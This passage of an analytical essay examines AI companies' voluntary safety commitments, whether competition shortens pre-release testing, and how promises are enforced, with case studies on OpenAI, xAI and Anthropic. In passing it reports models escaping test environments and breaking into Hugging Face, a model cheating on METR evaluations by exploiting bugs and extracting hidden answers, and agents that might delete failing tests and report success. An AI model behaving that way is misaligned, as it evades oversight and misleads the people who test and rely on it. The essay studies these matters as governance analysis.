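These scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could be keeping the other seven without leaving any public evidence. Apple, for example, scored zero on protecting its model weights, but it may have excellent protection and keep the details secret because they could help thieves.

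A company's conduct can also fall short of its published policy. The institute's reviewers compared whistleblowing policies with press reports and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Wang and colleagues would have missed such a mismatch because they used only what companies had published about themselves. Even the institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

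Being open can also make a company look worse. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before such use begins. That is sensible advice, but the other companies may do the same or worse, and they avoided the criticism because they did not disclose what they do.

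The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual Stanford project, has less trouble with this because it is presented only as a measure of how much companies tell the public. It scores developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself and its use in society. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the 2023 edition but used it to answer a harder question, whether companies keep their word.

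The scores also depend heavily on the markers' judgement. Vague promises are often easy to pass. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they chose to credit constructive steps without subtracting for contradictory ones. A vague promise can also be nearly impossible to pass if the marker reads it strictly. No company got the mark for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI got no credit for the $2 million AI education fund it had launched with Microsoft, because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations and impact.

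The scores don't measure what a company would have done without making a promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments than that signing early made those companies more careful, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what the companies were doing before July 2023 or compare them with similar companies that never signed, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories and scored them only once.

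### The researchers' replies and their advice

Wang and colleagues respond to the complaint that they penalise silence by arguing that the companies publicised these promises widely and have said they support transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. Each company can also raise its own score by publishing more. At least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose something useful without helping an attacker. This is a good argument that companies should publish more, but a weaker one that a company scoring zero has failed to protect its models.

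The companies' own accounts don't establish whether they kept their promises. Meta said that publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations met its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they read the promise as covering information beyond what is already public. Salesforce took credit for a bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic more usefully published a page listing its commitments beside the actions it had taken on each, so a reader who disagrees can at least see what the company is relying on.

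Wang and colleagues mainly recommend writing commitments that someone can grade. Each commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. It should also fit the company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that mostly uses other developers' models to guard model weights. As an example, they cite White House commitments from 2024 on sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

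They also want companies to report on their progress, for instance six months after signing, and to explain what they changed because of the promise. These reports would provide some of the missing evidence about what companies would have done anyway, although companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate the promise's effect.

Following this advice, a company that promises public reporting might commit to a deadline: by the day any customer can first use a new flagship model, it will either publish the results of its biological and cyber tests or list the results it has withheld and name the government body that has received them. An outsider could check whether the company kept this promise using the release date and the report.

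## Does competition shorten safety testing?

A deadline for publishing test results would make late reports easier to spot, but a company could still meet it by testing less. Many critics think competition pushes companies to do exactly that. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that releases a model earlier wins customers and money.
2. Careful testing takes time.
3. If a model causes a serious accident, people outside the company bear most of the harm.
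4. So each company tests less than all of them would prefer.

Competition could shorten safety testing even if no company is reckless. The head of a company might want the whole industry to test thoroughly but still cut the company's own tests for fear that a rival will cut its tests first and take customers.

### How well the premises hold up

Anthropic's chief executive supports the first premise, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei, 2026). But a short lead may be worth little if customers can switch easily, because a company that releases three weeks early may gain only three weeks of extra sales before they move to the better model. The lead is worth more if customers sign long contracts or build their own software around one model. Sales figures from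 before and after a delayed release would help show how much a lead is worth, though a company that overestimates the value of being first will rush anyway.

GPT-4 illustrates the second premise. Testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Testing may also be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

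Companies answer that computers now do much of the testing. OpenAI separates automated evaluations, which every model covered by its framework must undergo, from "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, which its Safety Advisory Group can request if it wants more evidence. OpenAI argues in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its tests have to keep up because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Running thousands of automated tests in parallel overnight saves time, but it works best for dangers that people already know how to score. Once people have spent two months finding a dangerous ability, a quick test can look for it in the next model, but that test may not find a new one.

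Human studies also take up a growing share of the schedule if everything else speeds up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, but an uplift trial in a laboratory still takes as long as the laboratory work.

The third premise is easy to support for the worst accidents. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company was worth $300 billion in April 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so other people would bear any damage beyond that.

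Smaller accidents do hurt the company responsible, though. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% extra computing power. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the former homeland security official Nick Reese suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. The comparison is limited because everyone knows which airline crashed, but investigators may never learn which AI model a terrorist used to help make a pathogen.

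### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, two companies are about to release competing models. If both test in full or both test briefly, neither gets ahead and each earns 50. If only one tests briefly, it reaches the market first and earns 70, while its rival earns 30. Brief testing also costs a company 6 in expected losses, which is the cost of the accidents it might cause, weighted by their likelihood.

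| | B tests in full | B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 30, B earns 64 |
| **A tests briefly** | A earns 64, B earns 30 | A earns 44, B earns 44 |

Company A earns 14 more by testing briefly than by testing in full, whatever B does. If B tests in full, A earns 64 by testing briefly and 50 by testing in full. If B tests briefly, A earns 44 by testing briefly and 30 by testing in full. B faces the same choice, so both test briefly and earn 44 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested in full.

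Before accident costs, brief testing earns a company an extra 20 whatever its rival does, so both companies switch to full testing only when the accident costs of brief testing exceed 20 for each. If those costs are 21, both test in full, but if they are 19, both still test briefly and earn only 31 each. Making accidents somewhat more expensive for companies can therefore reduce their earnings without improving safety.

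The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose a company that tests briefly also causes 40 in expected harm to outsiders. Neither company has a financial reason to count that harm. A court or an insurer could change the company's decision by making it pay only 15 of the 40, because 6 plus 15 is more than 20.

The example also treats the release as a single event, while real companies release several models a year. Each could test in full for as long as the other does. If one cuts its tests, it gains 14 once, then loses 6 on every later release because its rival cuts tests too. Testing in full is therefore the better choice if the company gives each release at least 70% as much weight as the one before it. But this works only if each company can tell whether the other has cut its testing. A safety report with dates and methods would let a rival check, but a six-page model card probably wouldn't.

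### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the same problem with any number of competitors. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

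The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival to the prize is worth *s* × *e*, since the prize exists only if the AI turns out safe. The team also adds *ε*/*n* to the chance of disaster, because it would have won anyway one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

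*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, its safety level is *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so a team with a narrow lead drops most of its precautions to stay ahead.

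When *μ* is 2, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
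| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a higher *μ*, the importance of capability in deciding who wins, because teams then gain less from skipping precautions. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. With many teams, the winner is then probably a strong one that doesn't need to skip precautions to win.

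The most surprising result is that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real research groups were close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish benchmark scores with every big release, which puts them much nearer the last column. Safety reports also publish results on what an AI system can do, though this probably adds little when the company already advertises the system's abilities. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't cover knowledge of a rival's precautions, which helps both sides hold back in the repeated version of the two-company example.

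The model also shows that the race argument can work without its third premise. In the two-company example, a company benefits from brief testing because accidents do it little harm. In the model, the winner loses everything in a disaster, yet teams still take risks because losing to a rival is also bad for them. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is high enmity in the model's terms. Enmity between ordinary commercial rivals is probably lower.

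The model assumes one race, one winner and one possible disaster, but real companies sell competing AI models at the same time and can recover from a bad year. I would therefore not read the percentages as forecasts.

Competition is more likely to shorten safety testing when companies are close to releasing at the same time. A company months ahead of its rivals gains little by cutting two weeks of tests, but if its rivals are only days behind, those two weeks could decide who releases first.

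### Accounts from inside OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, while GPT-4 was tested for six months. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the approach "reckless". The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

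OpenAI had committed to special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests require custom data, outside experts and fine-tuning, which means training the model further to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

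Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the unfinished versions it gave to testers were nearly identical to the final models.

The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because by 2025 OpenAI already had tests that it had to invent in 2022 and 2023. Heidecke's answer about automation is weaker for fine-tuning tests, because if OpenAI never ran them on its newer models, it saved time by skipping them.

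A second account, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (September 2026), reported that two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments.

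This is closer to direct evidence than the 2025 report, because the newspaper saw messages and the executives gave the release date as their reason. But the employees were worried about security during the tests, a separate question from whether the tests were long enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the missing monitoring differently, saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. Both explanations may be true, since hurrying would have left the company less time to discover that it had underestimated the model.

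OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the company's general security. Some staff who raised concerns came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. This is their impression of management's motives, but it comes from separate conversations over several years.

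### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

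The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They influence their companies' schedules, so they are in a good position to know what drives those schedules. They also have an interest in blaming competition, because that makes their companies seem less responsible for rushing. The statement is about the pace of AI research as a whole, so someone could sign it while believing that their own company tests its models for long enough. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed but wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

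### How long outside evaluators had

The clearest figures on testing time come from outside evaluators, mostly METR. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is a Substack post by miclchen, who collected these figures from safety reports and METR's publications with help from AI and spot-checked the results.

| OpenAI model | Release | Time METR had |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
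| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |

METR's testing time increased over these eleven months, contrary to what the race argument implies. The increase also complicates the Financial Times report, since at least one group had two weeks or more with o3 while others apparently had days. However, the figures cover only one evaluator and one company, and OpenAI could have given METR more time while giving its own staff less.

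The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives a similar figure for GPT-5, for which the longest continuous outside access lasted two to three weeks. That is shorter than the two months it took to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

Averages of this kind leave out models an evaluator never tested. The dated list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has no entries between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In that period, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI released Grok 4.20. Other outside groups may have tested them.

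More testing time doesn't guarantee a better result, either. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual guardrails, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating, and an extra week of the same tests would not have changed that.

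Evaluators also need information that only the company has. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that there was no reason to think the model was especially likely to hide its abilities. METR would have needed those assurances even with months to test the model.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its framework four days after the Financial Times report. It included a clause on what happens if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, and it must also meet three conditions:

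- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

A sensible argument for this is that if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unfiltered model, OpenAI's strict filters stop fewer attackers but still hinder legitimate biologists. The last condition also limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use that drop as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than its own.

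However, every company with such a clause could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful developer in the world. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk has risen. A second weakly protected model could add a lot of risk if it is more capable than the first or has many more users.

The clause covers safeguards, not testing, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI shortens its tests. It does show that OpenAI expected a rival's behaviour to affect its own standards, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. In ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply to those decisions, so competition could influence them without any public announcement.

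In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was rewriting the framework by August, so the clause may change.

### Testing after release

A company can defend a short test before release by saying that it keeps checking afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protection at every stage, from isolated environments during research to monitoring and safeguards against misuse after release. Millions of users will also find problems that no test team would think of.

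Correcting faults after release works well when they are common and reversible. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model agree with almost anything users said. An OpenAI employee had boasted that it was the company's fastest update to that model yet, and OpenAI withdrew it days later, as Lovely (2025) recounts in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Users had a flawed product for a short time, and some with mental illness may have been harmed.

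Testing a model after release is much less useful for rare, severe dangers. If a model gives one person the missing step in making a pathogen, the company can't undo that by withdrawing the model a week later. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. So a company could reasonably postpone tests for tone and accuracy until after release, but it should finish its biology and cyber tests first.

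### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition can lower standards but argues that it can also raise them, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

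This would change the two-company example. Suppose that when only one company tests in full, it takes staff and customers worth 15 from its rival. A company that tests briefly while its rival tests in full then earns 49 instead of 64, which is less than the 50 it would earn by testing in full. If its rival tests briefly, a company that tests in full earns 45 instead of 30, which is more than the 44 it would earn by testing briefly. Both companies therefore test in full. If the staff and customers are worth less than 14, both test briefly again. So the effect Amodei describes could exist but be too weak to make companies test in full.

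There is some evidence that companies copy one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that it drew on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which risks to track. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

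These examples show practices spreading, but they don't show that hiring or customers caused it. When Altman replied, an Anthropic researcher had already resigned with a public warning, and several industry leaders were already calling for AI development to slow down. Copying a framework is also easier than adding a month of testing. Amodei's account of what job candidates say is plausible, but he runs the company that benefits most from it. He also admits a tension in the strategy, since a company has more influence when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

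Researchers could test this better by recording when each company adopted a costly practice, such as human uplift trials. They could also ask people who turned down job offers from these companies whether the lack of that practice affected their choice. If the companies that lost more candidates for this reason adopted the practice sooner, that would support Amodei's view.

### Telling hurried testing from efficient testing

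The number of days a company spends testing a model isn't enough to explain why testing took that long. One company might test for ten days because it has automated most of the work, and another because it has already announced the launch date.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more evaluations. The safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It covers attempts to get around the safeguards, deception, and outside alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The short interval could mean that OpenAI put other projects aside to work quickly, or that it spent too little time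 testing the first model it had ever rated Critical.

Outsiders would need to see a company's test plan to tell whether it saved time by working faster or by doing less. The company could record its planned tests before starting and later publish which ones it had finished, shortened or dropped. Such a record would reveal the kind of problem raised in the fine-tuning complaint about OpenAI.

A company could also check its quick tests by choosing a few of its released models at random and giving experts another two months to test each one. If the experts found almost nothing that the quick tests had missed, the company would have good evidence that its testing was efficient. The company would lose no sales, since the models would already be on the market.

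To tell whether competition shortens safety testing, researchers would need testing and release dates from several companies. Automation should shorten testing fairly steadily, whatever rivals are doing. If testing times instead fell sharply whenever a rival was about to launch, competition would be the more likely cause. Researchers would also have to account for the size of each update, because a company may respond to a rival with a minor release that needs less testing.

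It would also help to know how often test results change a launch date. If a company's tests have never delayed a release, its models may be unusually safe, or it may set the date first and fit the tests around it. A finding has interrupted the schedule at least once, when OpenAI paused work on Astra after its August results.

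## What holds a company to a voluntary promise

If a company can gain by testing less than it promised, it needs some other reason to keep the promise. A promise is credible when outsiders can see a breach, when a breach harms the company, and when the company can't easily rewrite the promise once it becomes inconvenient.

Suppose a company would gain $14 million by skipping a month of promised tests, and would lose $40 million in business if people found out. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company does better by running the tests. If the chance is one in four, the expected loss is only $10 million, so it does better by skipping them. Suppose the company can also publish a new policy that leaves out the tests, and the bad press would cost it $5 million. It will do that at either chance of discovery, because changing the promise openly is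 cheaper than keeping it or breaking it secretly.

Some promises fail the first condition from the start. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the US government reviews frontier models, but by September the government had not published it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged President Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process. The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, since they could help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell whether companies kept their promises unless they know what the companies agreed to do.

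Some freedom to rewrite a promise is sensible, because nobody in 2023 knew which tests would matter in 2026. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The public can then see the change, but the company faces no penalty beyond any criticism that follows.

### What can make a breach costly

Bad publicity is often the first consequence of breaking a voluntary promise. Fortune and the British lawmakers criticised Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Google's reports have since grown from six pages to more than ninety. The criticism probably helped, though new laws and more dangerous models also gave Google reasons to write more. Publicity had less effect on xAI, which didn't answer Fortune's questions about Grok 4 and published the model card more than a month after the release.

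Much of the public's distrust also falls on the whole industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If people distrust all the companies equally, a company's reputation depends little on whether it keeps its word.

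Employees can see broken commitments that outsiders can't. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings about poor monitoring. The warnings embarrassed the company once the press obtained them, but by then its models had already broken into outside systems. Employees have more influence when they are hard to replace and willing to leave, and less when a non-disparagement agreement stops them from explaining why they left.

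Customers can punish faults they notice, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. But nobody can tell from using a chatbot whether the company ran its bioweapon tests, and most of the people a weapon would harm are not customers. A large business customer could do more by requiring the tests in its contract, because it could then sue if the company skipped them.

Investors can refuse to fund a company, but they don't necessarily want more caution. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that the people who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company that sells shares to the public does face legal liability if it misleads buyers. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity",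 according to Basu. That warning is candid, but it mainly protects Anthropic from claims that it hid the risk from shareholders, and it doesn't oblige the company to reduce that risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If investors accept that valuation so soon after the Hugging Face break-in, the break-in will have done little damage to OpenAI's standing with them.

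Rivals can hold one another to a promise if each keeps it only while the others do, as in the repeated version of the two-company example. Matching rivals can spread good practice, as when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. It can also lower standards, and OpenAI's clause about its rivals allows for this.

The threat of regulation gives companies a reason to behave well before a law exists, but only if they believe one may come. In the United States the federal threat is weak. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead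 of regulating them. Companies and their leaders can also spend money on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This makes it harder for critics to trust that the administration would punish a company like OpenAI, though it doesn't show that the gift changed any policy.

Some states have passed their own laws, so the threat of legislation is credible. It may also have shaped the White House accord of September 2026 by leading companies to volunteer what they expected lawmakers to demand. The accord's two main points, internal controls and outside auditors, had already appeared in state and federal draft rules, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

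Consumer-protection law can turn some voluntary promises into legal risks. Nobody has to publish a safety policy, but American law prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers about what they do. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. It was fined because the alleged deception violated an earlier settlement with the FTC. A first deception usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

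The law against deception works best on statements of fact. A company that says it tested a model for cyber abilities before release, when it didn't, has made a false statement. If it instead promises to pause in some future situation and later changes its mind, a regulator would have to show that the original promise was misleading, which is much harder. The regulator also has to be willing to bring a case. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

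Private lawsuits can also impose costs on a company, but usually for the harm it does rather than for breaking a promise. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access. The plaintiffs could win even if OpenAI had never made a safety commitment.

### A disputed reading: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most advanced coding model and the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher, whose group tracks breaches of company policies, argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards protect against the model itself pursuing harmful aims and are separate from filters against misuse by customers.

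In the introduction to the safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models also capable of long-range autonomy (roughly, working towards a goal for a long time without help).

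The idea behind this reading is sensible. A model that can write an attack but loses track of its task after twenty minutes is dangerous mainly when a human attacker uses it, so filters on user requests matter more than safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI also disclosed the gap itself, and outsiders would have had much less to debate if it hadn't.

But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. On its reading, the safeguards depend on an ability it can't reliably measure. That reading let OpenAI leave out the safeguards until somebody showed that the model had the ability, whereas a cautious company would apply them until it could rule the ability out.

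Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Whether or not they are right, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. Nobody fills the court's role for a safety framework, and Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle a dispute over the wording before a model ships.

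OpenAI could keep control of its framework and still reduce the problem by publishing its interpretation of an unclear rule before it has a model that the rule might affect. At that point, it wouldn't yet know which interpretation would be convenient.

### A narrowed scope: xAI's limit on lying

xAI's promise was much easier to check. In August 2025 the company published a risk framework with a numerical limit, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, so a model that is simply mistaken doesn't count as lying.

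One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

A limit can reasonably depend on what people use a model for. If a test mostly measures whether a chatbot will repeat a false claim about a company or a politician, it may not be a useful test for a tool that fixes software. A company that applied every test to every product would sometimes hold back a harmless product.

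Coding tools can lie in harmful ways. An agent might report that its program passed all the tests when it had deleted the ones that failed, or hide a change to a security setting. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater for models that act on their own than for chatbots, and this seems right, because people check fewer of an agent's steps. A high score on MASK is a good reason to test, before release, whether a model lies about its code, though it doesn't prove that the model would.

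The timing also counts against xAI. If it thought MASK was a poor test for coding models, it could have written an exception into the policy a week earlier. A company that adds an exception after seeing the score can exempt any product that fails.

Both the limit and the score were numbers, so anyone could see the problem, but xAI still released the model. Public visibility was not enough to hold the company to its promise without a penalty for breaking it.

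xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but compares it with the 50% limit, so it is presumably the share of answers in which the model lied. That could mean the limit had started to work, with xAI training the model until it passed. It could also mean that xAI aimed for the lowest passing mark. Either way, 50% is a weak standard, since a model can lie in almost half of these cases and still pass.

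### A rewrite: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained "if-then" commitments that required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place once a model reached a certain ability, or else pause. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic openly replaced the rule rather than reinterpreting it or exempting a product from it.

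One reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, is that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If tests showed that a model had crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic would have to slow down, which would devastate its business while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

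His argument is strongest where the evidence is unclear. Suppose seven biologists test a model, and three think it could help an expert team build a new pathogen while four think it couldn't. The company can side with the three without much disruption if that only means adding filters and a frank paragraph in the safety report. But if it means stopping work for a year, everyone involved has a reason to side with the four. A strict rule can therefore make the company's findings less honest even if no one deliberately lies.

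Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited competition, telling TIME magazine that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". As in the two-company example, if one careful company stops and the others don't, less careful companies still build dangerous models. The careful company also loses the money and influence it could have used to improve everyone's practices.

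These reasons make a fair case that an honest, weaker promise can be better than an unworkable one. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, the old promise gave the public false reassurance. Governments might have put off planning for a dangerous model because they expected the company to stop by itself. Under the new policy, they at least know that it may not stop.

One reply is that the old promise mattered only when keeping it would hurt Anthropic, so that harm is a poor reason for giving it up. Another is that Kaplan's point about competitors was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise. Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". While the promise was in place, Anthropic also had a reputation for the strongest commitment in the industry, and some employees may have joined because of it.

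Karnofsky's reason also supports a different remedy. If a company can't judge its own models fairly when a lot of money depends on the answer, it could keep the pause and let outsiders judge. Anthropic might object that few outsiders know enough about its models, or that it can't let a third party halt its business. But the first problem shrinks as evaluators gain experience and access.

Anthropic's actions since then give each side some evidence. In September 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", the kind of admission that Karnofsky hoped would become easier. But it also narrowed its threshold for biological weapons that year, after dropping its pause commitment. Dropping the commitment therefore did not end the awkward arguments about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

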